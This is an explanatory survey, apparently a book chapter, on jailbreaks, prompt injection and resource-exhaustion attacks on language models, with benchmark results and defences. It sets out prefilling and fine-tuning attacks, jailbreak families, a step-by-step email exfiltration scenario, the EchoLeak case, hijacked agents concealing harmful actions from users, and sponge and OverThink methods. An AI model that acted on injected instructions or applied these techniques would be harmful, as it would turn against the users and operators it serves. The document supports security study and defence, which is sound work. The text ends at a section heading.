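Twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the base model might give two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the tuned model might give them 0.55 and 0.45. The divergence is only 0.005. These numbers are invented, but the divergence measured for Llama and Google's Gemma was also high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

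A model can look safe in ordinary tests despite this, because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its beginning multiplied by the probability of the rest given that beginning. If training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.0005, the answer becomes 1,000 times less likely even if the second factor stays the same. But once the answer has a harmful beginning, training does little to stop the model from continuing it. In one experiment, a safety-tuned Llama model produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Random sampling can also produce a harmful beginning, which is one reason repeated attempts work.

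The usual training methods give a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never writes the middle of a harmful answer, so training never penalises it for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues therefore made the missing examples. They fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time, they put between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learned to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its normal behaviour. The table shows the attack success rates on the set of 330 requests.

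| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Gradient-guided search for an input | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The remedy worked best against the attack it most resembled but only halved the success of automated search.

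Later work has extended the idea. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of preference training that suppressed harmful text at positions 20–100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form, on average across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a signal already present in the model's hidden states. If a developer inserts, partway through an answer, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the hidden states at that marker show clearly whether the text so far is harmful, and the signal gets stronger as the harmful text gets longer. A model can therefore represent an answer as harmful while still writing it.

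### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Further fine-tuning can quickly undo safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. Safety training had made the first tokens of harmful answers very unlikely, so their loss and gradients were large. The first updates therefore had the greatest effect on these tokens, which refusals depend on.

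Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, though the effect varies a lot. The table gives the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks. The third column shows the results of a modified fine-tuning method that strongly penalises changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens.

| Fine-tuning task | Llama 2, ordinary method | Llama 2, first tokens protected | Gemma, ordinary method |
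|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | – | 1.8% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

A company that fine-tunes a model to summarise conversations has no obvious reason to retest the model's refusals, so it might not notice that they have changed. Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning reduced Llama's performance only slightly on the first two tasks, but lowered its maths accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. A provider that sells fine-tuning can impose this protection on its customers, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

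### Seven families of attack

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), sort jailbreaks into seven families by their main mechanism:

- Log-probability attacks use the model's scores or gradients to guide a search for an effective input.
- Shuffle attacks make small changes to the surface of a request without changing its meaning for a human reader.
- Model-based attacks use another language model to write and refine the prompts.
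- Multi-round attacks lead the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation.
- Flaw-based attacks exploit gaps in what a particular model's training covered.
- Strategy-based attacks use persuasion or framing that people have designed to make a harmful task look legitimate.
- Template-based attacks start from complete prompts and generate many variations of them.

The researchers ran 13 of these attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had the lowest average success rate, at 16.8%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 23.2%. Xu and colleagues describe this as a leap in robustness over older models. Newer models aren't automatically safer, though. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 2025 averaged 61.8%, slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo at 59.2%.

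The averages also understate the risk from an attacker who can choose the most effective method. Success rates on Claude ranged from 1% to 79.5%, depending on the attack. Strategy-based and multi-round attacks were among the most effective across models. Xu and colleagues suggest that multi-round attacks work because most safety training uses short, single-turn exchanges.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

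A jailbreak's success rate depends on what the tester counts as a harmful answer. Wei and colleagues counted any answer that addressed the original request, without checking its accuracy, so useless instructions counted the same as dangerous ones. A test of real-world danger would need experts to judge whether the answer would help someone cause harm.

Most large studies use a language model as the grader. Xu and colleagues compared several automatic graders with human labels. The overall success rate from Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying unsafe text, differed from the human one by 8.33 percentage points. A system of several cooperating models was within 0.34 points but used 18 times as many tokens. Graders sometimes relied on superficial signs, such as an agreeable opening, and sometimes misjudged harmful content inside a story.

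A grader can get the overall rate right while misjudging many answers. If 20 of 100 answers are harmful, and the grader misses ten of them and wrongly flags ten safe ones, the measured rate is still 20%. False alarms matter most for well-protected models. If 1% of answers are harmful and a grader flags all of those plus 5% of the safe ones, the measured rate is about 6%.

The number of attempts also matters, as the formula for repeated attempts implies. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts per request for each attack and measured how much the outcomes varied. The attack with the highest average success rate was also the least consistent, with an average standard deviation of 0.44. The maximum for a yes-or-no outcome is 0.5, which occurs when half the attempts succeed. A test with one attempt per request would miss many requests on which this attack could succeed with more attempts.

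### The MLCommons method

MLCommons, an industry and research consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a method for testing jailbreaks in February 2026 to make results easier to compare. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model receives harmful requests, first unaltered and then altered by an attack. The unaltered requests show whether the model gives harmful answers even without a jailbreak. In an earlier version of the benchmark, MLCommons called the difference between the safety scores from the two steps the "resilience gap".

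The gap is useful only alongside the scores. A model that answers safely 95% of the time normally and 75% under attack has a gap of 20 points. One that scores 70% and 60% has a gap of 10 points, but is less safe in both conditions.

Maple and colleagues also assign each attack prompt to exactly one category, based on how it manipulates the model, and report results by category. A developer can then see whether an update improved resistance generally or only to the best-known attacks. Under their method, testers document how they generate each attack, so others can repeat the test, and check whether an apparent difference between models comes from the grader.

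The method covers only single-turn attacks. It leaves out instructions hidden in third-party text and the multi-round attacks that worked well for Xu and colleagues. A good result therefore applies to a narrower set of attacks than a deployed system may face.

### Classifiers and other defences

Developers can add safeguards that don't depend on the model's own refusals. An input classifier screens the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before or while the user receives it. Because the output classifier can stop an answer at any point, it can catch harmful text even when the model hasn't opened with its usual refusal.

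Xu and colleagues tested five defences on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured the relative reduction in attack success, so a defence that cuts the rate from 40% to 10% scores 75%. The table shows their results averaged over the 13 attacks, weighted equally.

| Defence | Reduction, Mistral | Reduction, Llama | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 31% | 91% | 87 | 1.4 s |
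| Llama Guard as an input classifier | 69% | 58% | 636 | 0.8 s |
| Input classifier that uses hidden states | 88% | 92% | 298 | 3.2 s |
| Fine-tuning against harmful output | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0.2 s |
| Rewriting the answer | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 29.7 s |

A reminder adds little overhead but works well only on a model that already has strong safety training. The hidden-state classifier blocked at least 96% of successful attacks of 11 types on both models, but only 20–49% of those of the other two types, one of which was a multi-round attack. Xu and colleagues say that such defences still need testing against attackers who know how the defences work.

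Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used classifiers to screen the inputs and outputs of a commercial-scale model. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, used language models to generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing an early version, no participant found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. An improved version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 38,000 more refusals a day on a service with ten million daily requests. Most of these additional refusals would probably be mistaken.

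The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a first check on every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. The classifiers also judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it, since a harmful answer can look harmless in isolation. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack produced answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Both sets of results come from the company that built the defence.

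The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). However, the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

### Results for models of 2026

By July 2026, the strength of safeguards varied greatly between companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI, a research organisation. They collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways and 500 chosen by experts. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75%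 of requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-chosen | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The experts succeeded far more often than the random search, but mainly in the same areas, so they seem to have been better at exploiting known weak points rather than finding new ones. Safeguards can also improve in one area and not in others. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in any other area.

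Some combinations could work even if 1,000 random tries find none. If 0.3% of combinations worked, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so that rate would mean more than 300,000 working ones. Timm and colleagues also excluded adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies and are often stronger. They present the test as a minimum standard and say that passing it doesn't guarantee security.

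### Can developers solve the problem?

Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models and more safety data will be enough to prevent jailbreaks. More data doesn't remove the conflict between following instructions and refusing, and every new ability gives attackers another kind of input to try. They suggest that developers may have to teach human values from the start of pretraining. Xu and colleagues likewise trace the weakness to a model's general tendency to cooperate and to continue the text it is given. Attackers also have a basic advantage because a defense fails if even one method gets past it.

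The more optimistic view is that many current failures are ordinary engineering problems. Timm and colleagues found failures that, they argue, developers could prevent with publicly described defences that competitors already use. Qi and colleagues show that better training data can reduce at least one structural weakness. According to Wei and colleagues, stronger protection requires safeguards as capable as the model they protect. A weaker filter can't recognise a harmful request in a form that only the model understands.

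So far, the evidence fits the view that developers can make jailbreaking much harder but can't rule it out. The added difficulty is still worthwhile because many would-be attackers have little time or skill, and a provider can ban accounts during a long series of failed attempts. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, so later users may need almost no effort until the provider blocks it. People can also switch to a less protected service or a downloaded model.

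## Prompt injection

Prompt injection can make an application act against its own user, who may have asked only for a summary of the morning's email, whereas jailbreaks usually give users something they asked for.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

The system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved documents reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the special markers that separate them are also tokens. Training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing in the architecture stops a sentence in a retrieved document from affecting the output as strongly as a sentence in the system prompt.

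*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises, from several companies' documents, the order of authority that developers intend models to follow. The developer's own safety rules come first, followed by the system prompt and then the user's messages. Web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files and tool results have no authority. An injection makes the model follow text from a source with too little authority.

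A jailbreak attacks the safety rules at the top of this order, and the people harmed are often outsiders, whereas an injection overrides an instruction from the operator or the user, who is usually the victim. For example, a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to recommend a competitor has overridden the shop's rules but not the model's safety training. A harmful request to a model with no system prompt can only be a jailbreak, because there is no one else's instruction to override. Some attacks are both, such as a web page that makes a user's assistant write something it should refuse to.

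In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the indirect form. Indirect injection is the greater danger for agents, which can take actions as well as write text. NIST also calls it agent hijacking.

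### From an email to an unwanted action

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email, search their files and send messages. An attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker emails the user a message that contains instructions for the assistant, perhaps in text too small or faint for a person to see.
2. The user asks the assistant to summarise their unread email.
3. The software fetches the messages and adds them to the model's context, including the attacker's.
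4. The model predicts its next tokens from the whole context. If the attacker's text has enough influence, the model writes a command to search the user's files.
5. The software runs the search, because the user has given the assistant permission to do so, and adds the results to the context.
6. The model writes another command, which sends the results to the attacker.

The assistant may then write an ordinary summary, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. Each piece of software works as designed, and the attacker does not need the user's password.

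Stealing data through prompt injection requires text from an untrusted source, access to private data and a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails but can't see any files has little to steal, and one that can't contact the outside world can't send out what it finds. Prompt injection can still do harm without sending data out if the agent has the authority to delete files or make payments.

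Prompt injection can leak data through a channel that is easy to overlook, such as an image link. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain a company's internal data by sending an employee one email, which the employee didn't have to open. Damianakis and Psounis explain that the email's instructions were written as routine steps for a human reader, which helped them get past a classifier that screens for injections. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal documents and include in its answer an image link with private data in the web address. Loading the image sent that data to the attacker without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had not affected any customers.

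Injections have also appeared on public websites, though they are still rare. One scan of 1.2 billion web addresses found just over 12,000 injections, or about 1 per 100,000 addresses. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Other injections were pranks or harmless requests, such as asking an assistant to change its tone. The security company Forcepoint found one page with complete instructions for making a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

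### Why the database remedy doesn't carry over

A program can prevent SQL injection, in which a database runs a command that someone typed as data, by sending the command and the data separately. It first sends a command with a gap in it:

find the customer whose name is [gap]

The database interprets this command before it receives the name, so it treats whatever fills the gap as a name to look up, even if it looks like a command. This works because a database language has strict rules that divide every command into parts, and the program that reads it follows those rules exactly.

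A language model processes a request and a document with the same weights, and both affect every token it writes. It has no separate step in which it works out the request before it sees the document.

The separation would also be hard to define. A model can't usefully summarize a document unless the document can affect its output. Sometimes the user wants the model to follow instructions it finds, as when they ask an agent to install a program according to its manual. The same sentence could be a legitimate step in one file and an attack in another. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but cannot eliminate it in practice. OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said so publicly.

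### Measuring attacks on agents

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is a widely used benchmark. It simulates an office, a chat workspace, a bank and a travel service, and gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. Testers place attack text in the data that the agent reads while doing them. Combining the tasks with attackers' goals produces 629 security tests. After each test, ordinary code rather than a language model checks the simulated accounts and messages to see whether the agent did what the user wanted, what the attacker wanted, or both.

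The test measures both completed tasks and successful attacks, because an agent that did nothing would be perfectly secure. A defence therefore has to keep the attack success rate low while still letting the agent do its work.

AgentDojo comes with fixed attacks, whereas people can invent new ones. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% by model. The conditions favoured the attackers because they could see the whole conversation, which someone who plants a malicious web page normally can't.

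Attacks that beat the most resistant models also succeeded in 44–81% of attempts against other models, while attacks that beat less resistant models rarely worked on more resistant ones. A model's family and training affected its resistance more than its general ability did.

The security company Gray Swan has a benchmark in which an attacker gets up to 15 attempts. The version used in July 2026 had 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The table gives results that Anthropic published alongside Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

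| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2%. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 3.0% of the time. The measured rate was 2.0%, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios.

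By December 2026, Google had taken the lead on Gray Swan's public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks for Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures may not be comparable with those from July, because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to version 2.0 of the injection benchmark. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia.

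The same model can be secure in one kind of software and vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, and extra safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%.

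Coding agents can also be vulnerable to prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that an attack tool that adapts to the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The two coding tests may have used attacks of different strength, so this result doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 was weaker than the older model.

Opus 5 did much better in a web browser. Attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time without safeguards. With safeguards, none succeeded in 129 scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports. The safeguards look for injections in the text the model reads, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before they happen. This is a strong result, but a true attack success rate of 2% would still produce no successes in 129 scenarios about 7% of the time.

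### Training models to rank instructions

One kind of defence trains the model to give priority to instructions from more trusted sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes training examples in which a less trusted source contradicts a more trusted one, such as a web page that tells the model to abandon the user's task. The model learns to answer as if the planted instruction weren't there. In other examples the less trusted instructions agree with the more trusted ones, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore everything from a less trusted source.

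The model still has to identify the source of each piece of text, and an attacker can imitate the signs it relies on. Damianakis and Psounis cite work in which text in a tool's output copied a conversation's special markers and overrode the ranking. Software can remove exact copies of these markers, but a model may also respond to text that only resembles them.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used two automated tools to attack the small model Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 tasks where simple attacks had beaten the original model. Against the most effective of three new attacks, the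 copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks, while the copy trained on the smaller one failed on 11.

With only 40 tasks, a difference of this size could be partly due to chance, but three of the study's four comparisons showed the same pattern. The researchers think repetition is the likely cause. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reword that trick for every task, so thousands of examples may teach the model to resist only a few kinds of attack.

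The PIPETTE method gives the attacking tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of a set of 40 difficult tasks.

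PIPETTE didn't make the agent less useful when there was no attack. After training, the agent completed 64.95% of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before. The difference is only three tasks, so it is better evidence that the training did no harm than that it improved the agent.

PromptGuard, a detector, blocks any document it considers suspicious, which also removes information the agent may need. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, it stopped slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent completed only 16.19% of users' tasks.

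Large developers also use automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its other models before release. OpenAI says its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, so high scores on those tests are no longer much evidence of how the models would do against a stronger attacker.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

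The other kind of defence limits what can happen if the model follows an injected instruction. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which uses two language models and an ordinary program to restore some of the separation that protects databases.

Suppose a user asks, "Send the meeting notes to the address in Priya's last email." The first model receives this request but never the email. It writes a short plan in code to find Priya's last email, extract an address from it, find the notes, and send them to that address. The second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it can't use any tools. The ordinary program carries out the plan one step at a time.

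An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the plan was complete before the system read it. The instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Priya's, so CaMeL records where each value came from and who may see it. Before sending the notes, the program checks these records against a security policy, which might require the user to approve an address that came from an email.

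These checks are ordinary code, so persuasive wording has no effect on them. The guarantee covers the choice of actions and the movement of data, but not the truth of what the second model writes. If the user asks for a summary of an email, hidden text can still make the summary false. The operator also has to write suitable policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them.

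CaMeL makes the agent somewhat less capable. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL works least well when the agent must read untrusted text to plan its actions. The clearest example is the request "Do whatever this email asks," where the actions depend on the email's contents.

The loss compares well with that of a detector that discards whole documents. A trained model may lose even less and is easier to add to an existing product, but the evidence for its resistance is only a measured attack success rate, which a better attacker could raise. CaMeL is the stronger choice for an agent that can make payments or read confidential files, if its users' tasks are predictable enough to plan. A developer can also combine CaMeL with a trained model, since training may stop some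 of the false summaries that CaMeL allows.

### How much of the problem the tests cover

Testers cannot try every possible injection, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 different texts of 50 tokens. Damianakis and Psounis therefore group attacks by how their text influences the model, regardless of where an attacker puts it or what the attacker wants. They collected more than 440,000 attack texts from 20 public datasets and used a language model to sort 8,663 of them into six classes. The first author checked 300 of the model's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed closely.

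The table compares texts from 13 benchmarks with those from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. One text can belong to several classes.

| How the text influences the model | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Gives or changes an instruction | 99% | 99% |
| Imitates a trusted format | 35% | 76% |
| Disguises the wording | 5% | 69% |
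| Uses social pressure | 29% | 67% |
| Invents a role or situation | 14% | 4% |
| Dictates the form of the answer | 8% | 12% |

AgentDojo's attacks use four of the six classes. None uses an invented role or dictates the form of the answer, and only 8% disguise the wording. A defence could therefore do very well on AgentDojo without being tested against some of the methods people use when a simpler attack fails.

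The table probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat. One benchmark supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark texts, none of which disguised their wording. The competition also involved only email. Only about 2% of its distinct entries achieved their goal, so the table shows what attackers tried rather than what worked. Damianakis and Psounis describe the six classes as an approximation that new attacks could change.

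Most tests also end when the task does, but some agents store notes for later conversations. An injection could enter an agent's memory one day and affect an unrelated task weeks later. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests for attacks across sessions. Researchers have already shown such attacks are possible. In one study Chu cites, attackers with only ordinary query access planted false entries in an agent's memory in 98.2% of attempts.

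## Inputs that exhaust computing resources

A denial-of-service attack can make a model slow, expensive or unavailable without changing its answers. Traditional attacks flood a server with requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) explains that an attacker can instead send a neural network one ordinary-looking request that triggers far more computation than usual. Limiting the number of requests doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

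### Why the cost depends on the content

Each token in an answer requires another run of the network, and the model stops only when it generates a special end token. The wording of a request affects the probability of that token, and so the length of the answer. If the end token had the same probability q at every step, the average answer would have 1/q tokens, or 500 tokens for q = 0.2%. An input that lowered q to 0.005% would raise the average to 20,000.

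Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, give the price of GPT-5 as $10 per million output tokens. At that price:

500 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.005

20,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.20

The longer answer costs 40 times as much. At GPT-5.5 Pro's listed price of $270 per million tokens, the shorter answer would cost 13.5 cents and the longer one $5.40.

The provider's computation can grow faster than the price because the model attends to all the earlier tokens each time it generates a new one. After a 1,000-token prompt, a 500-token answer requires attending to about 500 × 1,250 = 625,000 tokens in total, counting repeats. A 20,000-token answer requires about 20,000 × 11,000 = 220 million, or 352 times as many. The rest of the computation grows in proportion to the answer's length, which is 40 times greater, so the total work of generating the answer grows by between 40 and 352 times.

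The attacker may not have to pay for the extra computation. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) considers attackers on subscriptions that charge a fixed fee for a certain number of requests, so longer answers cost them nothing extra. When an attacker plants text in a document, whoever runs the application that reads it pays.

### Sponge examples

Research on these attacks began with *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). A sponge example is an input that uses as much energy and time as possible for its length. To find one, the researchers started with a pool of random inputs, measured or estimated the energy or time each one used, kept the tenth that used the most, and combined and altered those to make the next pool.

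The method exploits two features of language models. Unfamiliar text breaks into more tokens, so a single typo can split a 16-letter word into seven tokens instead of four. Some inputs also make a model produce much longer output. The researchers tested RoBERTa, a model that classifies text, and several translation models. The table compares random text and sponge examples with natural text of the same length, all run on a graphics processor. Inputs were 50 characters long for RoBERTa and 15 for the translation models.

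| Model and task | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Delay, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, judging grammar | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| RoBERTa, resolving pronouns | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German (2018 model) | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English to Russian | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

These attacks used knowledge of the model's internals. When sponge examples made for one translator were tried on others, energy use and delay rose by only about 1.6 to 3.3 times. Image classifiers were much less vulnerable, because they do almost the same work for every picture. Their energy use rose by 1–3%, and only on simulated hardware that saves energy by skipping zeros.

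The researchers also attacked Microsoft's commercial translation service, using only its response times. A 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000 that is partly due to the very short initial time. Each attack took about 25,000 requests, from 50 rounds with a pool of 500 inputs. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that this kind of search can take prohibitively long, partly because the target gets slower as the search succeeds.

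### Checking the factor of 10 to 200

Yao and colleagues write that sponge attacks on large language models increase energy use and delay by a factor of 10 to 200. The range comes from an abstract by Shumailov and colleagues, who applied it only to energy use, and to vision and language models together. In the abstract of the final paper, from May 2021, they instead report that sponge examples frequently increased energy use and delay by a factor of 30 in language models, and that the effect on vision models was weaker. None of the models was a large language model in today's sense, so neither figure indicates how a current chatbot would respond.

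Any such factor also depends on how the operator has set up the model. According to Gu and colleagues, a later study of translation found that changing a single character or token could increase delay by 85% to 3,153%. The same study found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a maximum output of 500–600 tokens, far more than most translations need. If a normal translation has 20 tokens and the limit is 500, an attack that reaches the limit makes the output 25 times as long. With a limit of 5,000, the output would be 250 times as long.

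### Needlessly long reasoning

Reasoning models give attackers more to exploit because they may generate thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before a short answer. In the OverThink attack, the attacker puts an unrelated problem on a web page or in a document that an application will retrieve. The model solves this problem in its hidden reasoning before answering the user's question. The answer looks normal to the user, but the operator pays for the extra tokens.

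Problems that people find hard don't necessarily make models use the most tokens. Three reasoning models used an average of 8,923 tokens on problems from an international maths olympiad, less than half of what they used on a much simpler kind of puzzle. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models keep going longer when they can check each step and go back to correct it.

The attack was tested on nine models, using factual questions and stories that require several steps of reasoning. For six of these models, the table shows the increase in reasoning tokens and the accuracy before and after the attack.

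| Model | Factual questions: reasoning | Factual questions: accuracy | Murder mysteries: reasoning | Murder mysteries: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13× | 91% → 95% | 6× | 74% → 72% |
| GPT-5 | 6× | 84% → 80% | 6× | 80% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 13× | 76% → 72% | 5× | 58% → 66% |
| Claude 3.7 | 5× | 78% → 83% | 3× | 80% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6× | 89% → 87% | 2× | 58% → 52% |
| Grok | 11× | 73% → 70% | 11× | 78% → 72% |

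The answers mostly stayed correct, as the attacker intends. Across all nine models, average accuracy on these factual questions fell by one percentage point. On the murder mysteries it fell by five to six points, and eight of the nine models did worse. Each model was tested on only 50 mysteries, so a six-point drop amounts to three questions, but the pattern suggests that the planted problem can interfere with harder reasoning. On two other kinds of story, the average drop was one to two points.

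The largest increase was 46-fold, on a set of easy questions for which o1 normally used 160 reasoning tokens and used 7,440 under attack. The attack added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens in every test of o1, so the factor was high mainly because o1 normally used so few tokens on these questions. For GPT-5, the attack added about 2,800 to 5,000 tokens, or 3 to 5 cents per question. These figures are token counts, not measured delays, but at 50 tokens a second, 7,000 extra tokens would take more than two minutes.

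The attack also works on coding agents. Kumar and colleagues planted problems in the instruction files, documentation and code that such agents read. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 times in Claude Code and 12.7 times in the open-source agent OpenCode, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17. All the finished programs passed their tests. The figure for Claude Code excludes the extra files the agent wrote to solve the planted problem. Counting all its output, it used about four times as many tokens as normal.

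Newer models aren't necessarily more resistant. Without an attack, GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both used about 560 reasoning tokens on the factual questions. Under attack, GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini used 2,180.

Gu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb, which works through the attacker's own prompt, made models write 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as they write for ordinary requests. Another attack planted documents in the collection an application searches and raised token use by up to 13.1 times without changing the answers. *CODE* (2026) also uses planted documents to prolong a model's reasoning.

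### Effects on other users

A few expensive requests can slow down a service for everyone. Suppose 1% of requests take 40 times as much work as the rest. The average work per request is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 40 = 1.39

so the same computers can handle about 28% fewer requests. If the service was already running near full capacity, a queue will form.

Filling the memory that a server shares among its users may be a more efficient attack than lengthening answers. In one study that Gu and colleagues review, it did more damage and increased the wait for the first token of a reply by 20 to 280 times.

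### Limits and their cost to honest users

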